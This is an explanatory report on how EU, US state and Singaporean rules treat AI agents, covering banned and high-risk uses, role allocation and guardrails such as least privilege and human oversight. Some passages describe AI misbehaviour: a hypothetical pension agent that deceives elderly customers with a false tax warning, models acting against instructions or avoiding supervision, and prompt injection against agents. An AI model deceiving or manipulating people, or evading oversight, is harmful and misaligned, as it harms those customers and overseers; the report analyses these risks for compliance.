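# How regulation treats AI agents: use restrictions, guardrails, monitoring and the risk thresholds that trigger enforcement

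## What AI agents are and which kinds of rule reach them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through tools, with limited human supervision. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can search a database, run code, send a message or move money, then use the result to choose its next step. Companies use agents for customer service, recruitment, programming and bookkeeping. Lawmakers wrote few binding rules with agents in mind, so agents fall under laws on particular uses of AI, rules for sectors such as finance and medicine, duties on the companies that train the most powerful models, and general law on contracts and liability. These laws apply to different companies from different dates, and some of the most important had not begun to apply by December 2026.

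The EU's AI Act, the broadest AI law in force, does not define an agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes broad agreement that an agent, at minimum, takes in input from its environment and carries out actions that may affect that environment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller list. An agent plans, calls outside tools, completes intermediate steps without a person approving each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. The paper treats tool use as what separates an agent from a bare language model.

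### One task, step by step

Suppose a traveller opens a travel company's app and asks for a return flight to Lisbon and two nights near the conference centre for under 600 euros in total.

The app sends the request to a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. The app also sends the company's own instructions and a list of tools: a flight search, a hotel search, a payment service and an email account. The model splits the goal into smaller jobs and writes a call to the flight search. It cannot run the search itself, so ordinary software around the model runs the call on the airline's system and passes the results back as text. The model picks a flight and the software holds a seat.

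Then the hotel search finds nothing within the budget. A fixed script would stop there with an error, but the model tries another district or switches to a cheaper flight to leave more money for the room. Finally, it writes a call to the payment service, the software charges the traveller's card, and a confirmation goes out by email.

Several companies were involved. One trained the model. The travel company supplied the instructions, decided which tools the model could use, and could have added a spending cap or required the traveller's approval before payment. The airline, the hotel and the payment service ran the systems the model connected to. Searching for flights changes nothing, while holding a seat, charging a card or sending an email affects someone. A chatbot would have stopped at a list of flights, before taking any of those actions.

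### Why rules written for answers fit badly

The AI Act works much like product safety law. A provider states what its system is for, and the law assigns a risk class to that intended purpose. Providers of high-risk systems must check them before sale and again after a substantial modification. This suits a program that scores job applications, because it does one thing and a tester can feed it a thousand applications and inspect the scores.

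An agent is much harder to test before release because its actions depend on what other companies' systems return, so a test covers only a few of the very many routes it could take. Its legal class can also change with the systems it is connected to. In the mapping by Nannini and colleagues, a customer-service agent that handles orders and refunds mainly triggers transparency and data protection rules, but it becomes high-risk once a company connects it to credit or insurance decisions. They argue that an agent's legal profile depends on the field it works in, the outside actions it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect, and hardly at all on its internal design, since most agents share the same one. They advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

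It is harder still to decide whether a provider has modified a system that changes after release. An agent that stores memories of past tasks may behave differently in its sixth month than in its first, though nobody has edited the code. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Their conclusion does not rule out compliance by an agent with good records and tightly limited actions, and it draws partly on draft technical standards that were still open to revision when they wrote in April 2026.

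None of this puts agents outside the Act. The European Commission holds that the existing definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose model (a model able to do many different tasks, on which most agents run) already cover them. Nannini and colleagues agree, noting that the Act's definition already includes "varying levels of autonomy". The dispute is about whether companies can perform the duties that follow. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, does mention "Agentic AI", but in an annex of codes that set out which kinds of system an outside assessment body may certify, under a catch-all entry for emerging technologies that no other code covers.

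### Providers, deployers and frontier developers

Two of the three roles come from EU law. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses an AI system in its own work. In the European Commission's example of a tool that screens CVs, the company that develops the tool is the provider and a bank that uses it is a deployer.

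In the Lisbon booking, the company that trained the model is the provider of a general-purpose model. If the travel company built the app and sells it under its own name, it is the provider of a separate AI system, with separate duties. If it bought a finished agent from a software firm, that firm is the provider and the travel company is a deployer. The traveller, booking a private trip, is neither a provider nor a deployer. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a typical division of work in which the developer tests the system, documents it and writes the instructions for use, while the deployer decides how to use it, informs the people affected and follows the instructions. Laws such as the AI Act already divide duties by role. Mayer Brown suggests that companies also write the division into their contracts, with a way to adjust it when the rules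 change.

Ownership also affects who supervises an AI system. According to a recital in the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission's AI Office alone should oversee a system when the same corporate group makes both the system and the model it runs on, with exceptions where a sector has its own supervisor. The AI Office would therefore supervise a booking agent sold by the company that made its model, while a national authority would supervise one that a travel company built on someone else's model.

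"Frontier developer" is an American term. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines it as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same figures. A travel company will almost never meet these thresholds. In these state laws, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to third parties, so an American company that deploys a model is closer to the EU's provider than to its deployer.

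### Four routes by which law reaches an agent

Some rules depend on what a system is used for. The AI Act bans a short list of practices and places heavier duties on systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit or policing. Colorado's law on automated decision-making also imposes duties in consequential areas of life and divides them between developers and deployers. This approach suits an agent with one declared job much better than a general assistant, because a user can give the assistant a sensitive task that its provider never listed.

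**By sector.** Finance, medicine, aviation and machinery had regulators and rulebooks long before agents, and those rules apply whether a person or a program does the work. An agent that gives investment advice in the EU can trigger MiFID II, the EU's law on investment services. The AI Act's high-risk duties can also apply through a sector's own law instead of directly. The Omnibus moved machinery from the direct route to the sector route, and the Commission must write matching safety requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

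**By the capability of the model.** These duties fall on whoever trained the model, whatever agents other companies build with it. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, partly based on its autonomy and use of tools. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois also regulate by model capability. Rules based on capability can cover a dangerous model before anyone has built a product on it, but they don't cover a weak model that an agent uses badly.

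**General law usually reaches agents after harm.** If the booking agent pays for the wrong week, the traveller's remedies don't depend on the agent's risk class. The traveller has a contract with the travel company, consumer law may give a right to a refund, and the company may try to recover the money from its supplier. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive can also apply to agents. General law covers every agent, including those that no AI statute mentions, but a court usually acts only after somebody has lost something and can show who caused it. Data protection law is a partial exception because, although general, it applies as soon as an agent handles personal data.

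### The main instruments and their dates

Laws, bills and guidance on AI are easily confused, and even a signed law may not apply yet. The EU's high-risk duties, for example, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them, citing delays in both the technical standards that tell companies how to comply and the national authorities that would check compliance. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) records that the Omnibus, which made this change, entered into force on 27 July. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

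A high-risk system on the market before its compliance date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that puts a new model into its agent twice a year will need to know whether that counts as a significant change.

The American state laws take effect in sequence. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the codified text in New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315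 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its requirements for disclosure to the state and its protection for whistleblowers start in 2027, and its requirements for a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Instrument | Binding or not | Whom it addresses | Date of application |
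|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended in 2026 | Binding, in all member states | Providers and deployers of AI systems; providers of general-purpose models | Bans: 2 February 2025. General-purpose models: 2 August 2025. Transparency: 2 August 2026. New bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material: 2 December 2026. High-risk uses: 2 December 2027. High-risk products: 2 August 2028 |
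| California SB 53 | Binding state law | Frontier developers | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding state law | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding state law | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act | Binding state law | Developers and deployers of automated decision systems | On the statute book by November 2026 |
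| Singapore Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Not binding; government guidance | Organisations that use agents | None, as guidance |
| US federal bills on frontier AI | Not binding unless enacted | Mainly frontier developers | None while they remain bills |

Singapore's framework is the only entry written specifically for agents, and it is not binding. The United States has a comparable effort, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, launched in February 2026. It is also standards work rather than law.

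### What a legal threshold is

Lawmakers set a legal threshold in advance, and crossing it starts a duty or gives an authority a power. Some thresholds are simple to measure, such as 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue. Thresholds based on harm are harder, because harm has both a size and a likelihood. Suppose a booking agent overcharges one customer in fifty by 20 euros. Over a million bookings, the harm is practically certain and comes to 400,000 euros. Now suppose a frontier model could help somebody attack a power grid. That may never happen, but if it did, it could kill hundreds of people. A threshold based only on size would not cover the overcharging, however certain it is, and one based only on likelihood might not cover the grid attack. The New York and Illinois definitions of "catastrophic risk" include both likelihood and size. The risk must be foreseeable and material,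 and the harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident, so a million small overcharges could not be added together to reach the threshold.

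## Use restrictions: banned, excluded and high-risk uses

Use restrictions apply before anyone has measured the harm. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some practices outright, and Article 6 identifies high-risk uses, which are lawful under conditions.

### Practices that the law bans outright

The original Article 5 bans, in force since February 2025, cover practices such as manipulative or deceptive techniques, social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition at work and in education, with limited exceptions. A company that breaks them can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

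The European Commission considers two of these bans particularly relevant to agents, those on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The manipulation ban applies when a system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, that appreciably weaken a person's ability to make an informed decision. The person must also take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and significant harm must result or be reasonably likely. The exploitation ban applies, even without deception, when a system takes advantage of a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to materially distort their behaviour, and this causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

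Suppose a pension company gives an agent the goal of persuading customers not to move their savings elsewhere. The agent tries many messages and finds that a false warning about tax penalties works best. No employee wrote the warning or asked for it. Article 5 covers distortion that is either the objective or the effect of a system, so the company can't defend itself merely by pointing to an innocent goal. It could still argue over the word "purposefully", since nobody at the company chose a deceptive technique. That argument would not help if the agent had concentrated on customers in their eighties because they gave in more often, since the exploitation ban does not contain the word.

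According to the Commission, providers may have to build safeguards into their agents to avoid prohibited practices that are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The pension company's supplier would therefore be wise to test what the agent tells customers before release. Because the harm must be significant, Article 5 does not cover ordinary pushiness. An agent that talks a traveller into a 20-euro seat upgrade has probably not broken it, though consumer law may apply.

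An office agent can more easily break the ban on emotion recognition by accident. Many such agents join video meetings to take notes. If the provider adds a feature that reports which employees look bored, the agent infers emotions from faces at work, which Article 5 forbids except for medical or safety reasons. Outside work and education, the same feature is high-risk but lawful. The source of the inference also matters, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) counts inferring emotions from facial expressions, posture or the way somebody types as using biometric data, but not judging the tone of an article from its words.

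Two more bans, which the European Union added to Article 5 through the Omnibus, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. One covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material.

The recitals of the Omnibus set different tests for providers and deployers. A provider breaks the ban if it markets a system meant for making such material, or if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome of its system and it has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system to make the material, including by getting round the safeguards of a lawful system. It does not break the ban by generating the material accidentally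 or by doing lawful work on a system whose provider should have added better safeguards.

A clothing shop might use an agent to show customers how a garment would look on them. Try-on applications fall outside the ban as long as intimate parts don't show or the person has explicitly consented. If users can reliably get the agent to undress the person in an uploaded photograph, the agent's provider is in breach unless the provider has adequate safeguards, such as refusal training, content filters and a way to correct reported misuse. A prohibition in the terms of service would hardly count as reliable prevention. The shop is not in breach unless it uses the agent for that purpose.

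The same reasoning should apply when an agent sends the request to another company's image model, though there could then be a dispute over which provider's system "generates" the image.

California and China restricted narrower uses in 2026. The California law targets firing decisions made by AI alone. An employer could presumably still have an agent collect the evidence and draft a recommendation, as long as a manager decides. How much the law protects workers would then depend on how carefully the manager reviews the agent's work. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba were to disable humanlike custom agents. Disabling the feature is probably simpler for a platform than checking each user-built agent against the rules.

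### From intended purpose to high-risk class

A high-risk system may go on sale once it has safeguards such as human oversight. Article 6 sets out two ways into the class.

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product must be assessed by an outside body. Those laws cover lifts, toys and medical devices, among other products. The Omnibus tightened the definition of a safety component. A system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Functions that only serve convenience, automation, user assistance or efficiency don't qualify, although a component still counts if its failure would endanger people or property. An agent that answers tenants' questions about a lift is therefore outside Article 6(1), but one that decides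 when the lift is too dangerous to run is likely to be covered.

Article 6(2) concerns sensitive uses, and most office and consumer agents that become high-risk will do so here. Annex III lists eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment, management of workers and access to self-employment
- essential private services, public services and benefits
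- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Annex III covers only the uses listed under each heading, though the Commission can amend the list by a delegated act. An agent with permission to delete a retailer's entire customer database is not high-risk under Annex III, however much damage a mistake would do, because no entry covers that job.

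The entries are also narrower than their headings suggest, as two examples from the European Commission's draft guidelines show. An agent that scores consumers' credit is high-risk, but one that scores only companies, from their balance sheets, is not. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to look for money laundering acts on its own behalf, not for the police, so its system falls outside the law-enforcement entry.

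The provider decides whether an agent has a listed use by looking at the agent's intended purpose, as described in the provider's own instructions for use, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. The provider makes this assessment itself before the agent goes on the market, and national market surveillance authorities supervise. If the provider intends a listed use, the agent is high-risk from the start, even if nobody has used it for a sensitive task yet.

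In the Commission's view, human involvement does not change the purpose for which a system is used, so a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by requiring a manager to approve each decision. Human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems. It affects classification only as evidence that the system's own task is minor enough for an exemption.

### The Article 6(3) exemptions and the profiling exception

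Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that has an Annex III use but plays only a small part in the decision. The system needs to meet only one of four conditions.

| Exemption | What the Commission's draft would allow | What it would not allow |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for; spotting duplicate files | Scoring or ranking data, or labelling documents "useful" and "less useful" |
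| Improving work that a person has already completed | Flagging contradictions in a finished report | Producing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed decisions with earlier ones, for proper human review | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending a result in the particular case |

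The Commission wants authorities to interpret these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The conditions share the idea that an exempt system does not materially influence the outcome. There is no separate test of how dangerous the system is, so a provider that satisfies one condition gets the exemption even if some risk remains.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or likely behaviour. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for inconsistencies in an employer's hiring decisions. That function alone could qualify as pattern detection, but if the tool also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, it profiles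 them and stays high-risk. Sorting people by age or height, without predicting or judging anything about them, is not necessarily profiling.

A provider first decides for itself whether an exemption applies. If it relies on one, it must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the requirement. Authorities can later demand the written assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk duties.

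These exemptions are especially hard to apply to agents because developers often build agents from several parts. A provider could split a sensitive task into steps that each look harmless, with one agent extracting facts from CVs, another scoring them and a third sending invitations. Under the Commission's draft, authorities should treat such an arrangement as a single system when the parts together materially influence a decision about an individual. The draft mentions agentic systems by name.

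The draft is not quite consistent on how far this goes. One passage denies the exemptions to anything that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, that would deny an exemption to a tool that removes duplicate applications, even if the tool had no effect on who got the job. Another passage limits the rule to linked actions that together serve a high-risk purpose, and the next keeps the exemptions for procedural functions that are truly separable and don't feed into the decision. The narrower reading fits the Commission's stated aim of stopping providers from designing systems to avoid the rules. Still, a provider of a hiring agent would be taking a risk if it relied on an exemption for one module.

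### When somebody else changes the purpose

A system's class depends on the purpose its provider intended, so Article 25(1) of the Act addresses customers who use the system for something else. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The change of purpose rule also applies to general-purpose systems.

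Under Article 25(2), as amended by the Omnibus, the system's original provider must help the new provider comply. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write that this help includes technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. They add that the original provider owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system into a high-risk one.

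### A scheduling agent that ranks job applicants

In a hypothetical case, a software firm sells an office scheduling agent that reads calendars, proposes times, books rooms and sends invitations. The firm's website, contract and manual describe only these tasks. Some months after buying the agent, an employer has 80 applicants for one job. A manager gives the agent access to the recruitment inbox and tells it to rank the applicants and invite the best ten to interview.

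The agent was not high-risk when the firm sold it. A calendar tool is not a safety component of a regulated product, so Article 6(1) did not apply. The firm intended no use listed in Annex III, so Article 6(2) did not apply either. Booking interviews would probably not have made it high-risk, as long as someone else chose whom to interview.

The manager's instruction puts the agent to a use listed in Annex III, which covers AI systems for the recruitment or selection of people. Ranking applicants is part of selection. None of the exemptions fits. Ranking is a value judgement, so it is not a narrow procedural task. There is no finished human assessment for the agent to improve or compare with earlier ones. The ranking is also more than preparation, because it evaluates each applicant and determines who reaches the next stage. The exemptions would be unavailable anyway because the agent profiles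 applicants, processing their personal data automatically to judge how well each would do the job.

The manager's choice among the ten makes no difference. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, advises employers that a tool may be high-risk when it materially influences an employment decision, even if a person makes the final one. In this example, the agent has turned away 70 applicants before the manager reads anything.

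So the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, because it changed the agent's purpose. It also remains a deployer. The software firm must cooperate, unless it clearly specified that customers should not use the agent for high-risk purposes. A manual that doesn't mention hiring probably doesn't meet that condition. The employer now has to produce the same risk management and technical documentation as a company that builds recruitment software, even if it only wanted to screen CVs faster.

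The employer becomes responsible when the agent's purpose changes, but the high-risk duties only apply from 2 December 2027. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of European digital rights groups, criticises the Omnibus for delaying these important safeguards. Applicants still have some protection in the meantime, because data protection law applies as soon as the agent opens the first CV. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* also warns employers that AI tools which influence recruitment can create risks under employment law.

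The transitional rule exempts older systems until they are significantly redesigned. The Omnibus applies it to each type and model, counting from the first unit. An employer that in June 2027 set the agent to rank applicants could argue that its high-risk system was in service before December and that no duties arise until somebody redesigns it. An authority could reply that the agent was never lawfully on the market as a recruitment system. The recital on the transitional rule was written for manufacturers that sell many units of one design, and it does not cover a customer that puts an old system to a new use.

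Article 25 also does not specify whether a single improper request gives the whole system a new intended purpose or is only misuse under the old one. To put ordinary software to a new use, an employer would have to commission new code or at least buy another module. With an agent, one sentence from a manager is enough, and the company's directors may never hear of it. An employer that uses an agent to rank applicants every month would find it hard to call that misuse. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines that will explain Article 25's conditions in more detail.

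The manager could also have given a less explicit instruction, such as to fill ten interview slots from the recruitment inbox. The agent would then have had to choose ten of the 80 applicants somehow, and it might have compared their CVs to do so. The employer would have received a selection it never knowingly asked for.

### Can a provider exclude sensitive uses in its terms?

The firm in the example sold a narrow product, but a firm that sells a general office agent can't describe every use. It can easily add a clause to its terms that forbids hiring, credit and medical uses. Gardhouse and her co-authors say it is unsettled whether that clause keeps the agent out of the high-risk class. They argue that this matters more for agents than for other software, because an agent is adaptable and its use is hard to determine in advance. Authorities might have to accept the provider's description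 of its product, or they might be able to look at how customers use it. If they must always accept the description, systems with large effects on people could escape the Act's main duties.

In draft guidelines published on 19 May 2026, the Commission said that authorities should treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude those uses. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding such uses in the terms is not enough if the provider's examples, presentation or product positioning effectively promote them. Limits should be clear, concrete and the same across all materials.

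Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the draft as "much-needed clarity" and read it to mean that a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in every relevant document. That reading seems right, and it still lets a provider exclude sensitive uses, as long as it does so everywhere and advertises accordingly. The draft gives these results for the office agent.

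| What the software firm did | What the employer did | Class under the draft | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold the agent for scheduling only, in all materials | Used it for scheduling | Not high-risk | No high-risk duties arise |
| Sold the agent for scheduling only, in all materials | Had it rank applicants | High-risk after the change of purpose | The employer |
| Sold a general office agent with no consistent limits | Had it rank applicants | High-risk from the sale | The software firm; the employer is a deployer |
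| Excluded hiring in the terms, but showed the agent shortlisting candidates in its advertising | Had it rank applicants | High-risk from the sale | The software firm; the employer is a deployer |
| Sold a general office agent and excluded hiring in every document and advertisement | Had it rank applicants | High-risk after the change of purpose | The employer |

There are good reasons to let a provider's consistent exclusion of high-risk uses count when classifying an agent. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside that purpose. If every foreseeable use belonged to the intended purpose, the distinction would mean little. Under Article 25, a system can likewise be outside the high-risk class when its provider sells it and enter the class through what a customer does. Treating every agent capable of a high-risk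 use as high-risk would also oblige the provider of a general assistant to meet the requirements for border control and exam marking, although almost none of its customers will use it for either.

The argument against the exclusion is that it benefits the provider too much and is too easy to write. A provider that excludes hiring everywhere keeps its agent out of the high-risk class, and the same wording may also satisfy the exception in Article 25(2), which releases the provider from helping the employer. The employer would then have to document and test the agent without any right under that provision to see how it works. Gardhouse and colleagues describe this kind of imbalance more generally. Companies that make general-purpose models have more expertise and resources, while system providers and deployers know the setting in which people use the agent, so neither side can manage the risk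 alone. Gardhouse and colleagues add that, in some American settings, software providers have shifted risk management onto their users, who had less practical control.

Under the draft, an exclusion also depends on what the provider writes. A provider could forbid use for hiring in every document and still sell an agent that ranks applicants on request, because the Commission's general principles do not require a technical block, such as a refusal or a filter. Under the new ban on intimate images, by contrast, foreseeable misuse puts a provider in breach unless it has taken adequate measures to prevent it. Lawmakers could set a similar rule for general agents, for example by recognising an exclusion only if the agent usually declines the excluded task. That would be harder for hiring than for nude images, since a request to "summarise these ten people's experience" can be innocent or the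 first step in a selection.

The guidelines will not be binding even in final form, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft ended in the summer of 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft high-risk guidelines* that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Until then, the May text is the best guide to how national authorities are likely to read Article 6, but a provider that relies on an exclusion should expect the wording to change.

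### Colorado's test: how much the system influences a decision

Colorado's original AI law, SB 24-205 of 2024, based its duties on the type of decision instead of the type of product. It covered any AI system that, when deployed, made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. Consequential decisions included those about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and healthcare. A factor was substantial if an AI system generated it, it assisted in making the decision, and it could alter the outcome.

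The scheduling agent would easily meet that test, because its ranking comes from an AI system, the manager relies on it, and it determines which ten people get an interview. Nobody has to prove what the software firm intended, what its brochure promised, or whether the ranking changed the manager's decision. Even if she insists that she looked at the ranking and then made up her own mind, it is enough that the ranking could have changed the result.

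EU law also considers influence, but only after purpose. Under the AI Act, an agent with a listed purpose may be exempt if it does not influence the outcome, whereas under the 2024 Colorado test, influence brought a system within the law. The difference is greatest for a general agent whose provider has excluded hiring in every document. In the EU, its risk class depends on that exclusion until a customer changes the purpose, while under the Colorado test its status depended on what the agent was doing for the employer.

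An influence test is a burden for companies that develop agents. At launch, a company knows how it markets its product, but it can't know whether a customer will later let the output affect somebody's job. A developer selling to thousands of offices would have to either track how they use the product or prepare for the law to apply to some of those uses.

In November 2026, Mayer Brown cited the Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, a later law than SB 24-205, so the 2024 wording may not reflect current duties in Colorado. An employer that wants to use the scheduling agent for hiring there needs to check the later act's definition of influence and its start date.

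## Guardrails: limits, human oversight and stop functions

A guardrail is a technical or organisational limit on what an agent can do, such as a restricted permission, an approval step or a stop function. For high-risk agents in the EU, the main requirements are in Articles 9 (risk management), 14 (human oversight) and 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) of the AI Act. None applies before December 2027.

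### Articles 9, 14 and 15 at fifty steps a minute

The employer in the earlier example became a provider by having its scheduling agent rank 80 job applicants. If the agent takes 50 steps a minute, it opens all 80 CVs in 96 seconds. If the manager also lets it write to the 70 applicants it did not choose, it sends the rejections in another 84 seconds.

Under Article 9, the employer must identify and reduce the agent's risks, and reassess them for as long as the agent is in use. It can't examine every step beforehand, but it can examine each kind of action, such as opening a CV, changing a record or emailing an applicant, and consider how one mistake could lead to another. If the agent misreads a date and concludes that a candidate has not worked for ten years, the error carries through to the score, the ranking and the rejection. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to save versions of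 an agent's tools, memory and permissions at set intervals. Without these saved versions, nobody can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation.

Small error rates matter under Article 15 because they compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, its chance of getting all fifty steps right is 0.99^50, or about 60%. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to 95%. Real errors are rarely independent, but a provider that measures only single steps can still badly overestimate how reliably its agent finishes a task.

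Some tasks have no right answer to measure against. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, give the example of an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention. Ranking applicants has the same difficulty. Gardhouse and Oueslati find robustness a more useful idea, but argue that the Act concentrates on technical redundancy and neglects goals that shift gradually over a long task. On security, the Act names attacks such as data poisoning, which corrupts what a model learns from, but not prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains instructions aimed at the agent. Nannini and colleagues think Article 15 can still cover prompt injection, and that any standard that puts the article into practice for a system that calls tools has to address its permissions.

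Article 14 requires a provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, in proportion to its risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, and intervene or interrupt it. Nobody can check every step in real time when an agent takes fifty steps a minute. At ten seconds per step, checking one minute of the agent's work would take more than eight minutes.

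The article requires human intervention only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". Nannini and colleagues conclude from this phrase that a person need not approve every decision beforehand, except in biometric identification of people, where they regard the obligation as absolute. For other uses, the provider's risk assessment determines whether people check actions afterwards, watch them live or approve them first. Checking afterwards is not enough where an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

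### Singapore's voluntary framework

The AI Act describes the results that providers must achieve and leaves most of the methods to them. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published methods in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which is for organisations that build agents for their own use or buy them. Its four parts cover limiting risks beforehand, keeping people accountable, technical controls, and the responsibility of users.

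The framework is voluntary. Mayer Brown's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* (2026) notes that Singapore has no legislation specifically on the use of AI. A company that ignores the framework therefore does not break any AI-specific law, but the data protection act still covers the personal data its agents handle.

Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, announced the first version of the framework in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June, after more than 60 companies commented. The new version adds risks that arise when several agents work together, advice on choosing between types of control, and indicators of whether human reviewers are paying attention.

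On 7 October, a minister told Singapore's Parliament that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them (The Business Times, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). A week later, IMDA launched a kit for testing agents. In November, another minister said that Singapore was still developing safeguards and standards with industry and other countries (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

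### What the agent may access

The first guardrail limits an agent's access before it acts. IMDA recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task. For example, a coding assistant that already has up-to-date software manuals may not need to search the open web. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, tied to an accountable person or department, and the organisation should keep these identities in one central system. Permissions should expire, and the agent should not be able to pass them on. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

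In the recruitment example, the manager could turn a calendar tool into a high-risk system only because the agent could open the recruitment inbox. Under least privilege, the employer would have restricted the agent to calendars and room bookings, and her instruction would have failed. The rule of thumb would not have helped, because she was entitled to read the applications herself.

IMDA prefers limits in ordinary software to instructions in the agent's prompt. For example, an organisation can block a payment tool so that the agent's call fails, instead of only telling the agent not to use it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers should enforce permissions outside the model, because a model may act against a clear instruction. They explain that language models learn from texts that include many examples of people and organisations avoiding supervision, and that further training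 can accidentally reward the same behaviour.

IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, does this for payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the agent a credential that lists the employee records it may use and the largest total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Salaries and bank details stay inside that hardware, so the agent never holds them and can't leak them.

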